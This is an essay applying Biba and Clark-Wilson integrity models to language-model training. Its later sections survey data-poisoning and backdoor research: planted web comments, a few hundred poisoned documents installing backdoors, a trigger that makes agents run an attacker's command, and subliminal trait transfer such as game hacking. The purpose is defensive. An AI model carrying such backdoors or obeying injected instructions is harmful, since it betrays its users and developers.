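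The two models are closer here than the criticism suggests, because Biba's specially trusted program and Clark and Wilson's input procedure do the same job. Clark and Wilson also require the procedure to handle every input, keep a log and run only for listed users. In exchange, they accept a weaker kind of guarantee. Their conclusion depends on somebody having examined every procedure correctly, whereas Biba's theorem about where information can flow requires no knowledge of any particular program.

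Clark and Wilson also object that Biba has no equivalent of E1. Strict integrity lets any sufficiently trusted program write to the ledger, including one that has nothing to do with accounting. Steven Lipner had come closer in *Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications* (1982), which combined Biba's levels with the military secrecy rules and used categories to keep programmers away from live data. Lipner recognised that only approved programs should change business records. But the labels tied users to programs and users to data separately, so they could not restrict a file to changes made by a particular program.

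At the first workshop, Theodore Lee presented a way to enforce the Clark-Wilson rules with Biba-style controls. One working group, reported in Katzke and Ruthberg, accepted that this was possible but saw little use in it, because it thought users should not have to force a policy into a model built for something else.

### How much depends on people

Clark and Wilson admit that certification is complicated and prone to error, and that people must repeat it after every change to a program. They wanted researchers to move as much of the work as possible from certification to enforcement. At the second workshop, Maria Pozzo and Steve Crocker proposed doing some of this with a filter that would examine a program before use and determine whether it changes only the data it should, in ways the integrity policy allows. Somebody would still have to write that policy, and Pozzo and Crocker concluded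 that no single policy would suit a wide range of applications.

Separation of duty also fails if the people involved conspire. Auditors routinely state that they certify accounts assuming there was no collusion. Clark and Wilson accept the same limit, but argue that separation of duty has worked well in practice and that a company can make conspiracy riskier by choosing at random who performs each step.

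Setting up the separation takes work. Fixed lists are the simplest method, but a company may want one employee to request some cheques and approve others. The database group in Ruthberg and Polk designed a database for this that records who requested, approved and signed each cheque. Six simple comparisons ensure that these are three different people and that none of them is the payee. A seventh rule, that every field must hold a valid value before the cheque goes out, probably needs a certified procedure. The group expected anything much more complicated to be hard to maintain.

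Somebody also has to register the users, approve the procedures and maintain the lists. Clark and Wilson concede that their model relies on these privileged people more than secrecy controls do. The model also assumes that these people all answer to one authority. The assurance group pointed out that two companies exchanging orders and invoices have no common authority.

Clark and Wilson accepted the suggestion that "framework" might describe their work better than "model". Participants at the second workshop could not agree on a definition of integrity, and the operating-systems group there opposed writing official criteria for rating systems on integrity like those the US Defense Department had written for secrecy.

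Some data has no valid state to preserve. Clark and Wilson's reply mentions forecasts, which nobody can check against reality until the predicted time arrives. Their follow-up paper adds the example of an essay on market opportunities, which lacks the internal structure of an account. For such data they rely on attribution instead. The system records who wrote the text and every later change to it, and readers judge it by its author.

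## What operating systems learned from using the models

An operating system can enforce Biba's rules without knowing what any program is for, so they are easier to build in than Clark and Wilson's. But programmers did not write existing software with integrity levels in mind, and it freely reads configuration files, network traffic and other programs' temporary files. Developers who added integrity levels to operating systems therefore had to either stop some of this software from working or let some of it violate the rules.

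### Strict integrity and its exemptions

The XTS-400, a server that BAE Systems sold to military and government customers, comes close to the machine Biba had in mind. Its operating system descends from Honeywell's earlier secure systems and enforces both the Bell-LaPadula secrecy rules and Biba's integrity rules. Buyers have used it to build guards that pass selected information between networks at different secrecy levels. These guards need privileged software that can bypass the rules in a controlled way, so even this specialised machine depends on exemptions.

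FreeBSD, a free Unix-like system, offers strict integrity on ordinary computers through an optional module. The module's manual page, *mac_biba*, describes integrity grades from 0 to 65,535 and a special label, `biba/equal`, which counts as equal to every other label and so exempts whatever carries it from the integrity rules. FreeBSD's handbook for administrators suggests the module for a constrained web server or a source-code repository, but describes it as less useful on a personal workstation, router or firewall. It also warns administrators not to lock themselves out.

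Even a small job needs many exemptions. FreeBSD's *Nagios in a MAC Jail* shows how to isolate Nagios, a network monitoring program. It puts Nagios and a web server at grade 10 and human users at high. It then exempts device files, logs, temporary folders, mail queues and the mail program by labelling them `biba/equal`, and sets the Biba module to trust every network interface.

With these exemptions, Biba's theorem no longer holds. A grade-10 program can write to a file labelled `biba/equal`, and a high-integrity program can then read it. If ordinary file permissions also allow it, an attacker who takes over Nagios can leave a file in the temporary folder for an administrator's programs to read.

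### Programs that sink too low

In *LOMAC* (2001), Fraser describes an add-on that brought the low-water mark to standard Linux systems. It has two levels, high for system programs, libraries and configuration files, and low for users' files, downloads and the network. A file's level never changes, but a program drops to low as soon as it reads a low file or receives network data. After that, it cannot change high files or signal high programs. An attacker who takes over a web server therefore cannot replace system programs, even if the server runs as root, the account that can normally do anything on a Unix machine.

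Fraser wanted typical users to be able to live with LOMAC. The high files are roughly those that only root could change anyway, so most of its refusals are ones that users already expect. Speed was a minor cost, with a large compilation taking about 3% longer. There was no formal usability study, but the chief scientist at Fraser's laboratory once used a computer for 11 days without noticing that Fraser had reinstalled LOMAC on it. (The scientist used it only lightly during that time.)

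Temporary files caused more trouble because LOMAC treated everything in the shared temporary folder as low. Compilers and text editors write temporary files and read them back, so an administrator could not run `gcc` or `emacs` at the high level. Fraser proposed either giving each level its own temporary folder or labelling each temporary file with its creator's level.

An earlier version had a middle level, which protected more of the users' files. But people had to run separate text editors for middle-level and low-level files and remember which was which, so Fraser removed the middle level.

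Some programs cannot do their job if LOMAC demotes them. `pump`, for example, takes network settings from a remote server and writes them into a protected configuration file, which is the kind of flow LOMAC is designed to prevent. The system logger copies messages from low-integrity programs into a high-integrity log. LOMAC exempts both from demotion, along with `sshd`, which administrators use to log in remotely, and `lup`, which copies downloaded updates into the protected part of the system. If an attacker compromises one of these programs while it runs at the high level, LOMAC does not limit the damage.

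LOMAC also failed Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access. A program could map a file into memory and then change it without making a request that LOMAC could intercept. In early versions, LOMAC also checked one copy of a file's name and the kernel then fetched the name again, so a program could switch names in between. Fraser fixed this by making the kernel use the copy that LOMAC had checked.

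FreeBSD's *mac_lomac* (2012) documents a related module with many grades and a partial remedy for sinking. A program file can have a second label that makes the program start at a lower grade while keeping the right to rise again. Under the module's rules, a program that starts at grade 2 with the right to rise to grade 10 can read grade-2 files without losing that right, and it can write to grade-10 files. For programs like this, the low-water mark policy works the same way as the ring policy.

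### Windows enforces only the rule on writing

Microsoft added integrity levels to Windows Vista in 2007. Most programs run at medium, administrative tasks at high, and system services at a level above high. A few programs at particular risk, such as Internet Explorer in its protected mode, run at low.

By default, Windows enforces only the write rule of strict integrity. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* lists "no write up" as the default policy for every program and every labelled object. Resource owners can also stop lower-integrity programs from reading or executing a resource, but no option stops a high-integrity program from reading low-integrity data. This makes Windows closest to Biba's ring policy.

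According to Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?*, the Windows design assumes that programs which handle untrusted data either run at a low level or check the data first, though Windows does not enforce this. Microsoft rejected the low-water mark because a program may already have high-integrity files open when its level drops. Closing them all at once would disrupt the program, but if they stayed open, other low-integrity programs could tamper with the demoted program and reach the files through it. FreeBSD's two modules have settings for withdrawing access after a label changes, and in `mac_biba` the setting is off by default.

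Windows lowers a program's level in one case, when the program's file has a low label. The program then starts at low even if a medium program launches it. Windows therefore applies something like the low-water mark to the code it runs, but not to the data a running program reads. This compromise depends on telling code from data, so it would not carry over to a language model.

Microsoft made further concessions for compatibility. According to its *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*, an administrator's medium-integrity and high-integrity programs share personal settings. A medium program can therefore write a setting that influences a high one. Microsoft also stopped using integrity levels to protect Windows' own files. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista* notes that these files have no label, which makes them medium by default, and that ordinary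 access lists protect them instead.

### Trusting a program for one purpose

Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, returned to the low-water mark because they thought a program's history mattered. Their example is `insmod`, a Linux command that adds code to the kernel. An administrator sitting at the machine may need to run it. An attacker who has broken into the machine's file-transfer server may also run it, as root, to install a hidden backdoor. The command and the account are the same, but the attacker's command descends from a program that has received network data.

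Their system, UMIP, records this history in one bit. Each new process (a running program) inherits its parent's integrity level and drops to low if it takes in anything untrusted. Like LOMAC, UMIP needs exceptions, but it grants them for particular purposes:

| Kind of trust | What the program may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote administration point | Stay high after receiving network data | The remote-login program `sshd` |
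| Local service point | Stay high after receiving messages from low programs on the same machine | The program that manages windows on the screen |
| File processing program | Stay high after reading a low file | The text editor `vim` |
| Access exception | Use certain protected files or powers while low | The file-transfer server, which reads the password file |

LOMAC never lowers the integrity level of `sshd`, while UMIP lowers it if `sshd` reads a low-integrity file but not when it receives network data. UMIP also limits what an attacker gains from each exception. Someone who takes over the file-transfer server can read the password file by injecting code into the server, but loses that access on starting a command shell. The list of exceptions is still not short. The sample policy for the researchers' own server names 17 programs, 13 of them for access exceptions.

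Li and colleagues tested UMIP by giving themselves a remote root shell, as a successful attacker might have. UMIP stopped them from installing two well-known rootkits (tools for keeping hidden control of a machine), emailing out the password file and altering a user's web pages. However, UMIP does not examine the programs on its list. An administrator who lets `vim` stay at high integrity after reading a malicious file is relying on `vim` having no bug that the file can exploit.

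UMIP also reduces the work of labelling. LOMAC assigned levels through 25 rules about file paths. Because Unix lets one file have several names, the same file could be high under one name and low under another, and administrators had to avoid creating such files before they loaded LOMAC. UMIP takes its labels from existing file permissions, treating a file as low if any user may write to it and protecting it otherwise. These permissions are a better starting point than labels invented for the purpose because Linux users have been checking them for decades, but a permission set carelessly still produces a wrong label.

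UMIP uses a separate mark to record whether a low-integrity process has written to a protected file. This addresses an ambiguity in Biba's levels, which can represent either an object's importance or the quality of its contents. A system log contains messages from programs that have been in contact with the network, so its contents are suspect, but an attacker should still not be able to erase it. With a single label, an administrator must either treat the log as trustworthy or leave it open to low-integrity programs, whereas UMIP can mark it as both protected and contaminated.

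### Filtering only the inputs that outsiders can reach

Under Clark and Wilson's rule C5, a certified procedure must handle any outside input safely. A programmer who does not know which inputs outsiders can reach must guard all of them against hostile data. Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006) observed in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications* that an operating system's access rules can narrow down which inputs need this protection.

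They worked with SELinux, a set of Linux access controls from the US National Security Agency that specifies which types of program may use which types of file or connection. Their model, CW-Lite, considers each interface of a program, meaning each place where it opens an input. In the notation used earlier for Biba's levels, CW-Lite requires that

if information can flow from *s*ᵢ to *s* through interface *I*, and *s* does not filter *I*, then il(*s*) ≤ il(*s*ᵢ).

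A program may receive information through an unfiltered interface only from programs at least as trusted as itself. By contrast, Clark-Wilson, as Shankar and colleagues formalise it, requires a filter on every interface.

A modified version of SELinux enforces CW-Lite by giving each process two sets of permissions. The default set is for inputs that only trusted programs can influence. The second set covers the untrusted inputs the process needs. The programmer marks each interface that has a filter, and the process gets the second set only while opening a marked interface. An analysis tool then searches the SELinux policy for untrusted programs that can write to anything the trusted program may read under its default permissions. If it finds none, the program satisfies CW-Lite.

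The main test was OpenSSH, the software that provides `sshd`. Its developers had already separated the parts that need special privileges from the part that talks to the network. Shankar and colleagues found that the privileged parts needed three filtering interfaces: one for new network connections, one for commands from the unprivileged part and one for the terminal link to the user's shell. Only the command interface had to examine the data it received rather than just accept it or pass it on, and OpenSSH's developers had already built that filter.

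This makes certification much less work, partly because some of it is left out. Programmers use the mark to declare that a filter exists, but CW-Lite does not check that the filter works. Shankar and colleagues accepted this because they thought the demand for formal verification had kept people from using Clark-Wilson. An administrator also has to decide which other programs to trust. To stop untrusted data from reaching OpenSSH, the researchers excluded several programs from the system, including an older remote-login server.

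The analysis also found mistakes in the policy that came with Fedora Core 4, a version of Linux. For example, the policy gave OpenSSH's privileged parts unneeded permission to read from terminal devices that 200 untrusted types of program could write to. The policy's writers had often used shortcuts that granted permissions in large blocks. Even in 2004, the basic policy had more than 5,000 rules, far too many for anyone to trace these flows by hand.

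Such complexity can lead people to abandon the protection. Jiang, Liu and colleagues reported in *USEC* in 2026 that many companies running Linux disable SELinux. They describe controls like it as hard to configure and prone to breaking existing software.

### Who may raise an integrity level

All these systems rely on an administrator whose judgment of what to trust applies to everyone on the machine. In the late 1990s, Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov at MIT developed decentralised labels, which let people disagree about what to trust. An integrity label can record Alice's claim that only Bob and Carol may have influenced some data, while another person attaches a different claim to the same data. If a program combines this data with something that Dave may have influenced, Alice's list for the result must include Dave too.

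Any program may add a name to Alice's list, because this only weakens the claim about who was involved. Removing a name is an endorsement and requires Alice's authority. A compiler can check most of these labels before the program runs. Decentralised labels suit cases such as the two companies exchanging invoices, for which the Clark-Wilson model had no common authority.

An endorsement can be unsafe even when whoever makes it has the authority to do so. Suppose an administrator writes a script that endorses whichever file a certain web page recommends. The script has the administrator's authority, but the page's author chooses what becomes trusted. Myers and other researchers later developed rules to prevent this. Under robust endorsement, an attacker must not be able to influence whether something is endorsed or which thing is endorsed. The data itself may still come from an attacker, since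 only untrusted data needs endorsing.

LOMAC and UMIP have a simple version of this safeguard. LOMAC's `lup` can upgrade files only when it runs at the high integrity level, and only a high-integrity process can clear UMIP's contamination mark. A program that has dropped to low integrity therefore cannot upgrade anything else. But neither system can lower a person's integrity level, so an administrator can still read a convincing web page in a low-integrity browser and then use a high-integrity program to upgrade the file the page recommends.

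## Setting integrity levels for training data and for the trained model

UMIP could take its labels from existing file permissions, but a training corpus has nothing comparable. When a developer crawls a web page and saves it as plain text, the file's permissions show which employees may edit the copy, not who wrote the original. Someone therefore has to determine each source's integrity level from its history.

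### Four levels for a corpus

The scheme below is an illustration, not an existing standard. Each source gets the highest level whose condition it meets.

| Level | Who could have altered the data before the developer took its copy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Only the developer's own staff, and no one person alone | Examples written in-house |
| 2 | Named outsiders under contract, whose individual contributions the developer can trace | Contractor-written examples |
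| 1 | People the developer cannot name, but only through an organisation that checks what they submit | A newspaper's licensed archive |
| 0 | Anybody | Open web text |

Two kinds of data have no fixed integrity level in the table. Text written by a model takes the lower of the model's level and the prompt's level. An agent transcript, which records an agent's conversation and tool calls, takes the lowest level among the model, the user's request and everything the agent read.

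The rule sometimes assigns a level that a source's name would not suggest. Even if a web forum licenses its archive, as a newspaper might, the archive stays at level 0 because strangers wrote the posts. Customer emails are also level 0, even if they have never left the company's servers. If a contractor pastes in a chatbot's answers, those examples are model-written data, so the contract does not make them level 2. Level 3 requires a second person because Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats to AI integrity.

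The date when the developer downloads the data also matters, because a web address on the dataset's list may have a new owner by then. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could take over such addresses to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned images, for about $60.

### Why the label ignores how good the data looks

Quality scores are not a safe basis for integrity labels because an attacker can write well, although they would be easier to use, since developers already score web pages and discard the worst. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments planted under web pages would get through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on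 3.4% of them. To avoid attacking real sites, they replaced comments in their own copies of the pages.

About 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. Natural comments passed at 7.2%, which Graf and colleagues do not consider a significant difference. The filters removed most pages with comments but did little to separate the attacker's comments from anyone else's. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of all pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

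These filters score the page as a whole, so a good article can help a planted comment below it pass. A developer who can separate the article from the comments could give them different integrity levels. Otherwise the whole page has to take the level of its comments.

Attackers have already used sources that anyone can write to. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that this text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1. The text let users get around the model's safety restrictions.

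Labelling data by who could have altered it puts a lot of excellent writing, including Wikipedia, at level 0. A developer can still use quality scores to choose what to train on, but the scores shouldn't raise the data's integrity level, because the attacker controls what they measure.

### One low source sets the level of the model

In Biba's terms, a training run is a subject that reads documents and writes weights. Under the low-water mark, it drops to the level of the lowest document it reads, and the weights it writes can be no higher. For a model *M* that starts from weights *M*₀ and trains on documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ,

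il(*M*) = min(il(*M*₀), il(*d*₁), …, il(*d*ₙ)).

The minimum also includes the training code's level, but the data's level is usually the lowest. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl makes up 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of two other well-known open corpora. Any model trained on these corpora is at level 0, and so is almost every general-purpose language model.

A model trained on a million in-house documents and one web comment would also be at level 0. It is hard to prove that the one comment makes no difference, even though that seems obvious. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain that finding one example's exact effect on a neural network can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for it. Researchers use estimates instead, but estimates for single examples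 can mislead because a group of related examples can have a much larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects.

So a developer who wants to exempt small amounts of low-integrity data needs another reason to think the data is harmless. The obvious one is that a large amount of clean data dilutes it.

### Does clean data dilute the poison?

Souly and colleagues tested this directly. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got more text, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random, and the researchers ran every combination three times.

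At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens in the smallest models and 0.00016% in the 13-billion-parameter models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The lower share of poison did not make the largest models more resistant.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made almost no difference. Both backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data.

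A later experiment suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make an agent produce hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data, while runs with about 1,000 or more often did. The count still mattered more than the share, but the threshold was several times higher than Souly's.

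Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 600 requests to name a bird, all from a user called Michael and all answered with names that had gone out of use since the 1830s. When Michael asked these models general questions, at most 10% of the answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. They then added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 72% in one model and 77% in another, while it stayed low for other users.

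Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the task of naming birds always occur together, so training can attribute the odd behaviour to either. It mostly attributes it to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the odd behaviour, which leaves the name as the explanation. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

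*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)),

where *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, and *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The researchers illustrate it with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is then about 0.03 with no clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays near zero however much of it there is.

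The formula is only a hypothesis about the mechanism, and the experiments used small models and artificial data. But they rule out vetting a doubtful source by training a test model on it alone and admitting the source if nothing goes wrong. The Clark-Wilson workshop's database group had similarly found that certifiers have to examine procedures together if they share data.

Diluting corrupted training data with clean data helps against some attacks. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a model predicts clean text as the corrupted share of its training data, ε, grows. This loss was roughly proportional to a power of ε, so a smaller corrupted share does less damage. A developer can therefore rely on clean data to limit general vandalism, but not to stop a backdoor.

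Taking the minimum is a blunt rule, but a developer who replaced it with a tolerance would need to know how many low-level documents are safe. That number depends on an attack the developer has not seen.

### Does later training raise the level?

Developers usually finish training a model on smaller, more carefully controlled datasets. If this later training overwrote everything the model had learned before, it might be reasonable to give the model the integrity level of the later data.

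Souly and colleagues kept training some backdoored models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test the kind of fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as a note about a software change. Each document stated that file paths containing "anthropic" call for a certain command, which downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

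The clean training had three stages: example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on real tasks. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every request that contained such a path, and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the command at least once. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The final rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion.

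Before any clean training, the attack rarely worked because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents issue commands. The model learned that format in the first clean stage, which made the backdoor usable. A test between pretraining and fine-tuning would therefore have found little. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them and the clean one 58.3%.

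This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than Souly's. Hu and colleagues also did a single training run with only 2,500, using a rare string of characters as the trigger. The finished agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests, versus about 20% in a comparable run with the same trigger and the full amount of poison.

Graf and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%. Larger models therefore retained less of the poison than smaller ones, the opposite of Hu's result.

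The form of the poison, which the attacker chooses, may explain part of the difference. Graf's poison consisted of questions with biased answers. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, poison made of sample conversations worked on only 3.2% of requests, while documents that stated the rule worked on 92.7%. Clean fine-tuning may change how a model answers but do little to correct what it has learned as fact. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also measured different behaviour.

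Further training on clean data does not by itself justify a higher label for a model. Under the low-water mark policy, Biba's convoy planner could regain its integrity level only by restarting. For a model, restarting means discarding the weights and training again without the low-level data.

### Text that a model wrote

To try to avoid web text, a developer might train a model (the student) on the output of an existing model (the teacher), a method called distillation. Software or people can inspect the output before training, so it looks easier to control than a web crawl.

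Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from text unrelated to it, makes such inspection unreliable. In the original experiment, researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that more worrying traits can pass the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on its number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the others. In another test, a teacher cheated in a chess game that a player could win only by hacking the software. Students trained only on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same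 model before training.

Most of these students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. The French backdoor also transferred through ordinary text, but that took 50 times as many examples and reached 17% at best.

Checking the meaning of training text does not stop it from passing on the preferences of the model that wrote it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary sentences, and student models were trained on the paraphrases. The students became 19.1 percentage points more likely to favour dolphins when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

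It is unclear how often this happens in real training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually when the system message in the test differed from the one in training. Clarke and colleagues, however, saw a trait pass when they trained all the weights, though in most runs it faded with further training.

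Subliminal learning also seems to require that teacher and student start from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues found that a skill that passed between two copies of Qwen did not pass from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron. However, in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report hidden preferences that crossed between model families and survived every check they ran on the data, though the effect's strength depended on the share of poisoned data.

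Text written by a model should inherit that model's integrity level even if subliminal learning turns out to be rare, because the route from the teacher's training data to the student is an indirect path of the kind Biba's theorem covers. Subliminal learning can pass on traits that a reader wouldn't notice in the text, which removes the main argument for an exception, that somebody has read the text and found nothing wrong with it.

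If a web-trained model writes textbook chapters from in-house outlines, the chapters are at level 0, and so is any new model that trains on them. A model that only selects data also has some influence on the result, so the low-water mark, strictly applied, would lower a set of in-house examples to level 0 if a web-trained model chose which ones to keep.

Agent transcripts need particular care because developers like to train on records of successful work. If an agent followed an instruction injected into a web page, the transcript contains both the instruction and an example of obeying it. Training on that transcript could teach the model to follow injected instructions in later conversations, so an attack on one conversation would have a lasting effect.

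### Keeping data sources in separate modules

All this follows from mixing every source into one set of weights. A developer could keep them apart instead.

LoRA trains an add-on while the original weights stay frozen, so removing the add-on restores exactly the model that existed before. Suppose a developer trains a base model only on data at levels 2 and 3, then trains an add-on for it on web text. The model is at level 0 while the add-on is loaded and returns to level 2 when it is removed, because the web text never affected the base weights. Removing the add-on is equivalent to Biba's restart and takes almost no compute.

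This works only if ordinary software decides which modules to load. Many modular designs instead use a trained component, called a router, to choose them for each token. If the router has learned from web text, the author of a web page may be able to influence when the web module is active. Any output that mixes several modules also takes the lowest integrity level among them.

The harder problem is the base model, which would contain little knowledge without web text. FlexOlmo, a modular model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has the opposite arrangement. It starts from a shared model trained on public web data and adds modules for private datasets, so that the owners can withdraw their data later. That suits data owners, but it is bad for integrity, because the level-0 material is in the one part that nobody can remove.

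### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also divide the corpus into separate parts, train one model on each and combine their outputs by vote. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed this method, called deep partition aggregation, for image classifiers in 2020. Each document goes into only one part, so a poisoned document can corrupt only one model.

Statisticians have long used the same idea. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe how a single extreme data point can shift an ordinary least-squares line by any amount, because the method minimises the mean of the squared errors. If the method minimises the median instead, up to half the data can be bad before the line becomes arbitrary.

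Voting comes with a guarantee that anyone can calculate. Suppose the winning answer *A* gets *n*_A votes and the runner-up *B* gets *n*_B. In the worst case, every poisoned part makes its model switch from *A* to *B*, which takes one vote from *A* and gives one to *B*. With *r* poisoned parts, *A* still wins if

*n*_A − *r* > *n*_B + *r*.

Counting ties as losses, the largest number of poisoned parts the vote can tolerate is therefore

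*r* = ⌊(*n*_A − *n*_B − 1) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 50 models vote on whether an agent may delete a folder, and 34 say no, 10 say yes and 6 give no clear answer. The formula gives ⌊23/2⌋ = 11. With 11 poisoned parts the result would be at worst 23 to 21, and "no" would still win. A twelfth could produce a tie at 22. If the vote had been 26 to 20, the decision would tolerate only two.

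The guarantee holds whatever the poison does, so it covers backdoors, subliminal traits and poison that clean data strengthens. But it requires the models to be separate. If all 50 start from the same pretrained weights, poison in those weights reaches every model. The developer must also assign each document to a part independently of the other documents. Otherwise, an attacker could change several parts by adding one document.

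The worst-case assumption that one bad document controls a whole model is also pessimistic. If Souly's 250 documents were spread evenly over 50 parts, each part would contain five, far below the 100 that failed to install a backdoor. An attacker who needed 250 in every part would have to get 12,500 into the corpus. At Graf's rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to post comments on about 9.6 million pages.

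However, each voting model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, and every decision requires running all 50. Voting is even harder to use for free text. The models can vote on one token at a time, and the full answer then tolerates as many poisoned parts of the data as its closest vote does. But there are many good ways to phrase a sentence, so even models trained on clean data will often split their votes. Voting works better for questions with a few fixed answers, such as whether to allow an action.

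Voting also does not repair the outvoted models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) makes this point about consensus decoding, a related method that keeps hidden traits out of the output when only a minority of datasets carry them. The models trained on those datasets still learn the traits.

Under Biba's model, the result of a vote among level-0 models is still at level 0. The calculation gives someone a reason to endorse the result, on the stated assumption that an attacker reached no more than *r* parts.

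### Which of Biba's policies fits training

Strict integrity would forbid a high-integrity training run from reading web text. This is practical for a small model with a narrow job, such as a classifier that sorts a company's own forms, but it would remove most of the training data for a general-purpose language model.

The ring policy would let the training run read data of any integrity level and keep its own level. Biba allowed this only on the assumption that a program checks what it reads. Training adjusts the weights to make every document more likely, including the poisoned ones, without checking any of them.

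The remaining option, the low-water mark, describes the trained model most accurately. But it puts nearly every model at level 0, so the label can't be used to tell which of two models is safer. Biba's audit policy, which records corruption levels without enforcing them, can help distinguish them if the developer keeps a separate record for each stage of training. For example, one model might have used level-0 data only in pretraining, while another also used it in fine-tuning, which gave attackers a second chance to poison the model. If a source later proves to be poisoned, the developer can use the same records to find every model trained on it and every model trained on those models' output.

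A single label also makes the weights hard to protect. If the weights are at level 0, Biba's rules let any program overwrite them and any later training run add more web text. A developer could instead use two labels, as UMIP does for system logs. One would mark the weights as contaminated, because strangers influenced them, and the other would mark them as protected, so that only authorised staff and approved data may change them.

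### An agent that runs on low-integrity weights

Biba counted running code as reading, and an agent has to read its model's weights in order to run. Under strict integrity, an agent at level 2 could not load a level-0 model. Under the low-water-mark policy, it could load the model but would drop to level 0 as soon as it did, before anyone sent it a message. It could then change nothing above level 0, and labels on emails and web pages would make no difference because the agent would already be at the lowest level.

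An agent is useful only if someone endorses its weights, which means treating them as more trustworthy than their training data warrants. Designs that track only what enters the conversation depend on this endorsement implicitly. In the earlier email example, treating the conversation as trusted until the malicious message arrives makes sense only if the model is already trusted. Whoever deploys the agent should make that decision openly and limit it to particular uses, as UMIP does with its exceptions.

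The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted shows how risky the endorsement is. Its trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's own request, so the agent would try to run the attacker's command even if every message in the conversation had a high integrity level. Labels on the conversation therefore cannot catch the attack, but a reference monitor outside the model can if it checks the command itself before the agent runs it.

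## Admitting data to a training run through certified steps

Under Biba's rules, the developer of a general-purpose model must either give up web text or accept a model at level 0. A business has a similar problem with typed orders and invoices, which it cannot refuse, and Clark and Wilson's model admits them through certified procedures. A developer can try the same with web text if somebody can certify the procedures.

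### What the rules correspond to in a pipeline

| Clark-Wilson | Training pipeline |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained data items | Raw web scrapes, contractors' submissions, downloaded datasets |
| Constrained data items | The approved dataset and the saved copies of the model, called checkpoints |
| Transformation procedures | Text extraction, filtering, deduplication and training itself |
| Integrity verification procedures | Comparing files with their recorded hashes, auditing samples of the data, testing checkpoints |

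A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

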